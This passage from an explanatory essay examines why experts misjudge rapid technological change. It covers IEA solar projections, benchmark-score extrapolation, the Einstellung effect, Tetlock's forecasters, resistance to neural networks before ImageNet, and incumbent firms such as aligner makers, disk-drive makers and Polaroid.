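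Longer forecasts were less accurate. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of 140 British experts, nearly all of them questioned in the second week of April 2020. The experts' median forecast was 30,000 British deaths by the end of the year, and laypeople's was 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36% of their ranges for deaths did. The death toll depended on lockdowns and a second wave, so these errors are not clean evidence of a bias against exponential growth. The experts were also too pessimistic about the worldwide death rate, which they put at 10 per 1,000 infections, more than twice the later estimate of 4.55.

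### The solar projections

Solar power provides a much longer record. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn with scenarios for each energy source. Its critics have compared the main scenarios with the solar capacity later installed, in gigawatts (GW).

| Edition | Projection in the main scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
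| 2002–2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | about 50 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | reached by January 2015 |
| 2015 | yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | above that level in 2014 and 2015 |
| 2018 | yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | over 600 GW in 2025 |

The first row comes from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. The next two come from the Energy Watch Group, another critic of the IEA, as reported in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2018 projection is in pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's first count for 2025 was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Other counts go up to 664 GW.

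The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, using a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency started from the latest actual figure and projected roughly constant additions from there. Constant additions make total capacity rise in a straight line, so the agency was redrawing that line every year, like the forecaster with the doubling quantity. Yearly additions actually grew by about 29% a year between 2015 and 2025.

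The agency projected other quantities much more accurately. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025) examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and, according to pv magazine, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those of solar power much too low. Over a few years, growth of a few percent a year is almost a straight line, so a linear projection can work for a quantity growing at that rate but fail badly for one growing by 29% a year.

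### "If the policies change, the numbers do change"

Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, defended its scenarios to journalists in November 2015 by saying they are not forecasts, pv magazine reports. He explained that the agency bases each projection on the government support in place that day and raises its figures when support increases. He added that solar had matched a different scenario, which assumed strong climate policy.

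The argument has some force. If a projection assumes today's policies will continue and governments then change them, the outcome doesn't refute it. The scenarios also had no probabilities attached, so they are weaker evidence of an expert miss than a stated forecast would be.

But additions can grow even when policy stays constant, because more projects become profitable as panels get cheaper. The agency also encourages people to treat its main scenario as a guide to the future. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the agency describing the more recent version as the "prevailing direction of travel".

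Research firms that sell predictions of what will actually happen also forecast too little solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected developers to install 124 to 157 GW in 2021. It later raised that to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, and the industry passed that within about two years. The agency's assumption about policy therefore can't explain the whole error.

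The actual cause is less clear. Koomey suspects that modelers built arbitrary limits on growth into their software. The psychology experiments tested people guessing by eye, whereas the IEA's numbers come from a large computer model. Both produced lines that were too straight, but not necessarily for the same reason.

### Expert estimates against two formulas

Costs allow a more direct test, because researchers have asked experts for probabilities and can compare the answers with simple rules. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, did this for six energy technologies. They used two rules:

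- Wright's law: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.
- Moore's law, in its general form: cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Meng and colleagues made forecasts from various past starting years and scored them against actual costs in 2019. The formulas did better than the experts. Their ranges included the actual cost more often, and their middle estimates were closer to it. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas did, despite their worse record. But every method, including the formulas, underestimated progress in almost every technology.

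Social pressure may be part of the reason. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher quoted in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, thinks experts who predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar has already fallen that fast.

Underestimating growth can also make cost forecasts too high, even when they use the right formula. This example uses Wright's law with an illustrative 20% cut in cost for each doubling of capacity. The world had 180 GW of solar capacity in January 2015. Adding 50 GW a year would have brought the total to 730 GW after eleven years, which is two doublings and a 36% fall in cost. Instead the total passed 3,000 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*. That is about four doublings, which gives a fall of about 59%.

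CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* is good evidence that experts underestimated progress in energy technology, but weaker evidence about technology in general. It includes the caveat that it covers one period and a group of related technologies. If a common cause, such as cheap manufacturing or government support, lowered several of the costs at once, the six results are not six independent tests.

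### A score that cannot pass 100%

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. The score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't go above 100%. A more suitable scale is the log-odds, which has no upper limit:

log-odds = ln(successes ÷ failures)

Suppose a system starts with a 2% success rate and its log-odds of success rise by 0.75 each period. The ratio of successes to failures then grows by a factor of about 2.1 each period.

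| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 46 | 65 | 80 | 89 |
| Gain in points, before rounding the scores | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 10 |

A straight line through the second and third scores predicts about 34% for the ninth period, but the true figure is 89%. Continuing the percentage growth rate between those two scores gives nearly 600%, which is even further off.

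The middle of the curve looks like a break. Someone who saw the score creep from 2% to 8% might reasonably pay little attention, then see it go from 29% to 65% in two periods and look for the breakthrough that caused it. But the system improved by the same amount on the log-odds scale in every period. A small rise in the log-odds changes the score in proportion to

score × (1 − score)

which is 0.0196 at a score of 2% and 0.25 at 50%. The same improvement therefore adds almost thirteen times as many points in the middle as at the start.

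For example, a test might have a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. A weak system that improves a little can do only a few more easy tasks. When its ability reaches the difficulty of the typical task, the same improvement lets it do many more. After that, only the hard tasks are left, and progress appears to slow down.

A straight line on the log-odds scale correctly predicts 89% here because the example assumes steady growth on that scale. Real scores may not follow it, and low scores are a poor basis for estimating the slope, because changing each reading by one task can change the forecast greatly. On a 100-task benchmark, if the second and third readings were 5 and 7 correct answers instead of 4 and 8, the log-odds line would predict 39% for the ninth period. If they were 3 and 9, it would predict 99%.

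### Growth that levels off

The opposite error is to project fast growth past the point where it stops. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all exponential processes run up against some limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe the long run better. The standard version is the logistic curve, on which

growth per unit of time = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y* ÷ *K*)

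Here *y* is the current size, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. When *y* is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, so early data contain almost no information about *K*.

Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 and at first almost double each period, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three periods they stand at 7.5 and 7.9, too close to tell apart if the measurements can be off by 10%. After ten periods they stand at 91 and 506.

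Epidemic forecasters have made this error too. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case forecasts still predicted more deaths than occurred.

Solar installations now seem to be leveling off as well, at least for a time. According to PV Tech, growth in yearly additions slowed from 85% to 32% and then to 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects additions to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. Extending the 29% growth rate of the previous ten years would have given a forecast of more than 800 GW.

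The main cause is a policy change in China that made solar producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. China's installations are heading for 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Several large markets also produce more solar power at midday than they can use. The trade association SolarPower Europe, which in June forecast a smaller fall, warned against reading the fall as a structural slowdown, as pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports. It expected installations to keep growing in every region outside China.

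The IEA again projects a plateau, with 632 GW added in 2030. This time BloombergNEF expects much the same, at 658 GW. Even if they are right, the older projections were far too low. The reduced figure for 2026 is six times the 90 GW that the IEA's 2018 scenario showed for 2035.

### When to trust the trend

Simple extrapolation is most likely to beat expert judgment when the record is long, the steps are small and frequent, and the cause of the growth seems likely to persist. The forecaster also has to project a rate, on a scale that suits the measure. Costs of mass-produced energy equipment met these conditions well. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) tested forecasts of this kind on historical data, then used them to estimate that a rapid switch to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

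Extrapolation fails when growth nears a ceiling, when funding or policy support changes, or when a new technology starts setting the records, as the airplane did for the speed of crossing the Atlantic in 1919. It's also unreliable when the only data are a few noisy early readings, as with the benchmark scores of 4% and 8%.

Specialists can see some of these changes coming but misjudge their size. China reformed its power market in 2025, but in August 2026 BloombergNEF still expected the world to add 649 GW that year. It cut the figure to 556 GW in November.

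A reasonable way to combine the two is to start from the past growth rate and ask anyone who expects a slowdown what will cause it and roughly when. In 2015 Birol could point only to the current level of government support, but governments could raise it, and falling costs were making it less necessary. Forecasters in 2026 can point to lower prices in China and to power that grids already cannot absorb.

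## How training and professional standing narrow what experts consider

The solar modelers got new figures every year but kept projecting roughly constant additions. Experts often stay with a method that works fairly well, and psychologists can produce the same behavior in a laboratory within minutes. Professions can reinforce this behavior through how they train, hire and reward people.

### When a familiar answer hides a better one

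In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Luchins first gave his participants five problems that this method solved, then problems that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for instance, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3.

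*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants in an experiment by Luchins missed a shortcut after working through five practice problems. Luchins then set a problem that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with only 5% of people who had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Crooks and McNeil gave people between zero and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. A warning helps somewhat. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of participants found a shortcut when Luchins told them "Don't be blind."

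People in the water-jar experiments had only a few minutes of practice, so Bilalić and colleagues studied experienced chess players instead. They showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The players could win in five moves with a "smothered mate", a sequence that every serious player learns, or in three with a less familiar solution. Players who missed the short win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the short win. Weaker players saw only this second version.

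| Players | Number | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

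When the familiar solution was present, chess players performed about as well as players rated 600 points lower. Under the standard rating formula, someone rated 600 points below an opponent would expect to score about 3% against them. Strong players greatly underestimated this effect. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

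All the players said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an eye-tracking experiment with two new groups of candidate masters that explains why they failed to find one. Those who saw the position with both solutions kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. None of them found the shorter win, but everyone in the other group, who saw only a version without the smothered mate, did.

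All six grandmasters in the chess study also noticed the smothered mate first, but they found the better line within seconds, so the results don't support the idea that the greatest experts are the most blinkered. When Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, made the familiar move a blunder, every expert avoided it. Experts are most at risk of missing a better option when their usual method still gives decent results, because then nothing prompts them to look for one.

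Forecasting a technology is harder than finding a chess move because a forecaster has to judge methods that may not exist yet, while the short win was already on the board. The experiments show how a competent person can overlook an available alternative, but not how often one is available.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave more than 82,000 probabilities, mostly on questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

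Tetlock grouped the forecasts by the probability stated and scored them on two measures:

calibration error = average of (stated probability − how often those events happened)²

discrimination = average of (how often those events happened − overall base rate)²

Someone who always gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of real knowledge. Suppose an expert gives half of a set of events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, but the first half happen 70% of the time and the second half 30%. The expert can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but the calibration error and the discrimination are both 0.04, so they offset each other. The expert's overall accuracy, measured by average squared error, is the same as that of someone who gives every event a 50% chance.

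The experts Tetlock studied did little better overall than a rule that gave every outcome the same chance, and they did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain failed to happen.

Tetlock also used a questionnaire to sort participants by how they reasoned, with labels borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explained events through one big theory, while "foxes" drew on many smaller ones and changed their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, where they knew enough to build a persuasive story around almost any prediction. When their forecasts were wrong,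 they often said they had nearly been right or had only got the timing wrong.

Tetlock's research is good evidence that detailed knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about engineers. Many technical experts work with physical laws and get prompt results from their own experiments, which commentators on foreign politics seldom do. Tetlock also avoided easy questions, on which experts might have done better. People with one big theory may differ from the others in other ways that affect accuracy. And overconfidence can lead experts to predict too much change as easily as it can lead them to miss it. The closest finding in technology is that two simple formulas predicted energy costs better than experts did.

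### Why a wrong "yes" costs more than a wrong "no"

An expert who sees the merit in an odd idea may still have good reasons not to support it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal will succeed with probability *p*. Let *G* be what the reviewer personally gains by backing a success, and *L* what the reviewer loses by backing a failure. Backing the proposal is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

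If a failed proposal would hurt the reviewer nine times as much as a successful one would help, the reviewer has reason to support only proposals with at least a 90% chance of success. But the public could gain 19 times as much from a success as it loses from a failure, in which case any proposal with more than a 5% chance of success deserves support.

Concern for their own standing tends to make experts cautious about new ideas, because backing a bad idea is more visible than rejecting a good one. Colleagues remember who championed a project that collapsed. When a reviewer turns down a good idea, it usually disappears, or succeeds years later somewhere else, and nobody checks the old reviews. The energy experts who risked ridicule by predicting an 80% fall in the cost of solar power faced the same imbalance.

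Reviewers mark down unfamiliar work. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score the same 15 medical research proposals at a leading American medical school. The most novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own specialty, perhaps because specialists see more flaws. The study couldn't establish whether the novel proposals deserved better.

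Hiring then affects who counts as an expert. A candidate who uses an unpopular method usually has fewer papers in leading journals and fewer senior people to write references. Students notice this and choose other methods. After a decade or two, few people in the field may know the unpopular method well, so a survey of experts will show a broad consensus against it, due partly to evidence and partly to who stayed in the field.

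### Barber on scientists' resistance

The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", published in *Science* in 1961, that historians had written at length about churches and ideologues opposing science but had neglected opposition from scientists themselves. He traced this opposition partly to ideas, such as attachment to an existing theory or a preference for one style of explanation, and the rest to social position. Scientists paid less attention to discoveries by people of low standing, by outsiders to a specialty and by the young.

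One of Barber's examples comes close to a natural experiment. Lord Rayleigh, already an eminent physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

Barber thought some resistance was unavoidable and did not conclude that scientists are generally closed-minded. But he chose cases in which the discovery turned out to be right. They show how good ideas can meet resistance, not how many bad ideas scientists rightly resisted.

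### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Direct tests of whether established scientists accept major new theories more slowly than newcomers have given the claim little support. A more indirect test comes from Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

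The economists identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half of those 452 were 61 or younger. The economists compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which the scientists who died had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive. All the results exclude the elite scientists' own papers.

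After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by past collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though this increase could not be distinguished from no change. Non-collaborators produced about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1% for their year, but no more of the least cited ones. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield, and they relied more on recent ideas and less on the dead scientist's work.

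Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that award research grants, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. Their output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with about 4% after that of a less cited one. Outsiders' output didn't measurably rise where more of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels.

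These results don't show that the stars were wrong. The newcomers mostly addressed the field's existing questions and did not overturn its findings. Their total output didn't rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society gained, and they warn against applying the results to other sciences or to industry. The study is evidence that a leader can narrow a field's range of ideas. But it measures who enters a field and what they write about, and contains no forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about why experts miss sudden change.

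### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives the right answers on examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. By the late 1990s, banks were reading checks with networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had built at Bell Labs. Even so, most researchers in machine learning and computer vision had moved on to other methods by the early 2000s.

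Researchers had several technical reasons to doubt neural networks. Training a network takes many small corrections, and they feared it would get stuck at a mediocre solution. Support vector machines, a rival method that Vladimir Vapnik helped invent, had a single best solution that a computer could reliably find. Large networks also had so many adjustable connections that they seemed bound to memorize their examples instead of learning anything general. On the small photo collections of the time, systems using hand-designed features often did better.

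Other objections concerned what counted as good science. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, described some rejections in a 2019 lecture. In 2007 a leading conference turned down one of his papers because it had already accepted another on the same subject. Around 2010, a reviewer rejected a paper by LeCun that beat the best existing results, arguing that the system learned everything itself, so researchers could learn nothing about vision from it. Hinton gave this account after neural networks had succeeded, but there is also evidence from the time. In 2012 LeCun wrote to the organizers of the main computer vision conference to protest the rejection of another paper, which reported record accuracy in labeling the parts of a scene.

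Few of the doubters left a forecast that anyone can score. Vapnik was an exception. In March 1995 he bet a dinner that by March 2005 no one in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and he lost because people were still using them. Reviewers who rejected papers gave no date or probability, and many may have thought only that other work was more promising.

Funding was scarce but never ran out. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for a small program, led by Hinton, that brought the remaining enthusiasts together. He, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading advocate, all held university posts. The data came from a separate project that also struggled for support. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, wanted to collect labeled photographs of nearly every kind of object. She has recalled failing to win federal grants for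 the project, but she went ahead, paying online workers small sums to label the pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, appeared in 2009.

### The ImageNet contest

From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly contest. Each entrant trained a system on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested it on new photographs. The system could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none was right.

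| Year | Winning error rate | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network |

Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the 2012 winner. Using extra training pictures lowered their error rate further, to 15.3%. The best team using another approach had 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner a year earlier. The network had 60 million adjustable connections, about 50 for every training photograph, which was just what critics had warned against. But the students kept it from simply memorizing the photographs by showing it altered copies and switching off random units during training. Getting stuck at poor solutions was also much less of a problem in large networks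 than researchers had feared.

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, which put the 2012 result only about three years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. Two contests are too few to establish a trend, but the figure fits the group's finding of no discontinuity of more than ten years in image recognition. Much of the surprise was about which method had won.

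People watching neighboring fields had some warning. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network to cut the error rate in transcribing telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The same year, a Swiss group's network beat the average person at recognizing German traffic signs. Vision researchers could dismiss these as different or easier problems. Like the chess players, they had a familiar approach that worked, and it was still winning the ImageNet contest.

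Opinion changed quickly after that. At the contest's 2012 workshop, researchers argued about whether the result would extend to other vision tasks. In November 2013 a Berkeley group that included Jitendra Malik, a senior figure in the older style of vision research, showed that it extended to locating objects in photographs. The group's network raised the best score on a standard test of that task by more than 30%. Most contest entrants used neural networks in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. By then Google had bought the Toronto team's company, and Facebook had hired LeCun to run a new laboratory.

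A field that had resisted an approach for over a decade adopted it in about two years, without waiting for a new generation of leaders. The contest made this easier because entrants didn't have to persuade a reviewer that their method was respectable, and everyone had accepted the scoring in advance. Many sciences have no such test, and disputes in them can last much longer.

### The case for strict filters

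Neural networks are a memorable case because they succeeded. Most unconventional proposals fail, and researchers who took all of them seriously would have little time for anything else. Suppose 1,000 unconventional proposals include ten good ones, and reviewers reject 95% of the bad proposals and half of the good ones. The rejects would then include about 940 bad proposals and five good ones, so anyone who later went through them would have to test almost 190 for each good one.

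These numbers are invented, but they show why a few famous rejections don't prove that a filter is too strict. Reconsidering every rejected idea is justified here only if one good idea is worth more than about 190 times the cost of a test. A rejection can also be informative even when reviewers make many mistakes. In this example, one proposal in 100 was good before review, compared with about one in 190 of those rejected.

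Strict filters can also help a field in its early years. Azoulay and colleagues note that shared assumptions let researchers build on one another's work, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take the risk of starting one. Mental habits can be useful too, since the chess players who missed the three-move win still found another way to win.

However, experts can hold on to their reasons for rejecting an idea even after it has become much easier to test. In 2005, a fair trial of large neural networks on photographs would have required someone to collect and label a million pictures first. By 2012, the labeled pictures were free to researchers, and Krizhevsky trained his network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. By then, the old doubts were a poor reason to skip a trial, though they had been reasonable when one took so much work.

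## Why established firms misjudge the technology that replaces them

Vision researchers switched to neural networks within about two years, and most of them mainly had to learn a new method. An established firm also has to deal with factories, departments and customers built around its older technology. Business scholars have studied for decades why such firms lose their lead when a technology changes. Some of the firms misunderstood the new technology, but others understood it well and still didn't act, so a firm's collapse doesn't by itself show that its forecast was bad.

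### Skills that lose their value

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published a study of airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, summarized in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. They followed each industry from its birth to 1980 and found that established firms usually introduced the breakthroughs that built on their existing skills, while newcomers usually introduced the ones that made those skills obsolete. Knowing how to run a vertical cement kiln, for example, was little help with the rotary kiln that replaced it. Industry analysts' forecasts were also less accurate after a breakthrough than before it.

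The same invention can help one industry and hurt another. Established airlines could fly jets using much of what they already knew. But established aircraft makers underestimated how much the jet engine changed the way an aircraft's engine and body affected each other. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) counts this misjudgment as one reason for Boeing's rise.

An established firm whose old skills become obsolete won't necessarily lose to its competitors, because it may be able to hire or buy the new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer drug discovery, argues that both the loss of old skills and access to new ones have to be considered. Still, an established firm's staff are poorly placed to judge a new technology if they lack the skills it requires.

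### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark wanted to explain why apparently minor changes could ruin experienced firms. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. An "architectural" innovation leaves the parts much as they were but changes how they work together. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans. It still has a blade, a motor and controls, but the weight of the housing may start to affect how well the blade works.

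Once an industry settles on a design, firms stop asking how the parts should fit together. A fan company, for example, sets up a motor group and a blade group, and each learns which facts about the other's work it can ignore. Engineers try the solutions that worked last time. These habits save time while the design is stable. But when the way the parts fit together changes, the groups keep discussing the old questions because nobody is assigned to ask new ones.

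Henderson and Clark tested the idea on aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed, but the arrangement of the components changed four times, and each time the leading firm lost its lead.

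| Generation of aligner | Leader's share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, no figure |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The figures cover sales up to 1986, when the second steppers were still new.

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask touches the wafer, which can damage the mask, so Kasper added the option of holding the mask slightly away from the wafer. The mechanism that set the gap had barely mattered before, but now it had to hold the mask in exactly the right place and perfectly parallel to the wafer. Kasper modified the mechanism only slightly.

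When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed the customers' processing errors, which it believed had caused most problems with its older machines. Canon then brought out an aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A Kasper team examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Perkin-Elmer's mistake was closer to a forecasting error. Its engineers accurately predicted how the individual components of scanners and steppers would improve, but they failed to see that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give steppers a decisive advantage.

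Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several such episodes, so their study can't show how common the problem is. They also mention other causes, including rapid changes of top management at Kasper. But nearly every leader invested heavily in the next generation, so lack of effort was not the main problem. Henderson later found that established firms in the industry got less out of such spending than newcomers did, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*.

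### Customers who prefer the old product

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School reached a different explanation by studying disk drives. He drew on the specifications of more than 1,400 models and interviews with over 70 executives. He popularized the argument in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

In the late 1970s, firms that made 14-inch disk drives sold them mainly for mainframe computers, which needed 300 to 400 megabytes. The first 8-inch drives held only 10 to 40 megabytes, so mainframe makers had no use for them, but makers of smaller computers did. The small drives improved quickly and by the mid-1980s were good enough for the cheaper mainframes. By Christensen's count, two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and the rest were about two years late. He thought these firms had the engineering ability to make the smaller drives but were listening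 to their best customers.

Those customers can be right about the present and still be a poor guide to the future. If a new product improves faster than customers' needs grow, it will eventually satisfy them:

years to catch up = ln(need ÷ capacity) ÷ ln((1 + growth in capacity) ÷ (1 + growth in need))

Suppose a drive holds a fifth of what a customer needs, and its capacity grows by 40% a year while the need grows by 15%. The drive will take about eight years to catch up, and until then the customer will be right to say it is too small. A firm could see the change coming by comparing the two growth rates, but not by asking what customers want this year.

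Christensen's best-known example is Seagate, which led the market in 5.25-inch drives. Its engineers had built 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985, but makers of desktop computers weren't interested, and managers shelved the project. A new firm, Conner Peripherals, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, a year before Seagate did.

### How well Christensen's theory holds up

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the evidence for this theory of "disruptive innovation" in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), a *New Yorker* essay. Slate (2014) highlights her point that Seagate, supposedly a typical victim, was still a leading maker of disk drives. Seagate had bought Conner in 1996. Christensen may well be right about why Seagate shelved its small drive, but the company kept its place in the industry even though the decision made it late to one market.

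In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked about 80 experts whether all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books on disruptive innovation fitted four parts of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts.

| Part of the theory | Cases that fitted |
|---|---|
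| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| Improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

If the four parts were unrelated, chance alone would produce between four and five complete matches, not many fewer than the seven found.

The check was lenient toward the theory in two ways. Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had chosen the cases, and when experts disagreed about a case, King and Baatartogtokh accepted the answer that favored the theory. But there were about as many experts as cases, so many of the judgments must rest on one or two people.

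The economist Joshua Gans, writing in Digitopoly, objected that the theory only concerns well-run firms, so the 24 cases in which incumbents weren't improving should not count. Excluding them would raise the share from 9% to 13%. He also considered the second part inessential, which matters more because the fewest cases met that part. Without it, anywhere from seven to 47 cases could match, and the published counts aren't detailed enough to narrow that range. Baatartogtokh replied that, in Christensen's own account, newcomers get their opening because incumbents improve beyond customers' needs. But Gans has a point, since a newcomer's product can catch up with customers' needs even if the incumbent's never exceeds them.

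Christensen and colleagues (2018) also write in *Disruptive Innovation* that the theory's core concepts are widely misunderstood. In Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor describes the theory as a work in progress that has matured under constant questioning.

But revisions can also protect a theory from its failed predictions. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, recalls that Christensen used the theory to play down the iPhone's prospects, then later decided that the iPhone had disrupted personal computers instead of other phones. If supporters can adjust a theory this way after the event, it is not much use for forecasting. King accepts that the seven matching cases show the process sometimes occurs.

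None of the four parts concerns what incumbents expected to happen, so the 9% figure doesn't measure how often they made bad forecasts. For that, we need evidence from inside a firm.

### Polaroid's digital camera

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is an in-depth study of Polaroid, which dominated instant photography. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film. "All the money is in the software," one person told Tripsas and Gavetti, meaning the film.

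Polaroid started early on digital photography. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a lecture for MIT students that draws on the study. By 1989, digital imaging accounted for more than 40% of its research and development spending.

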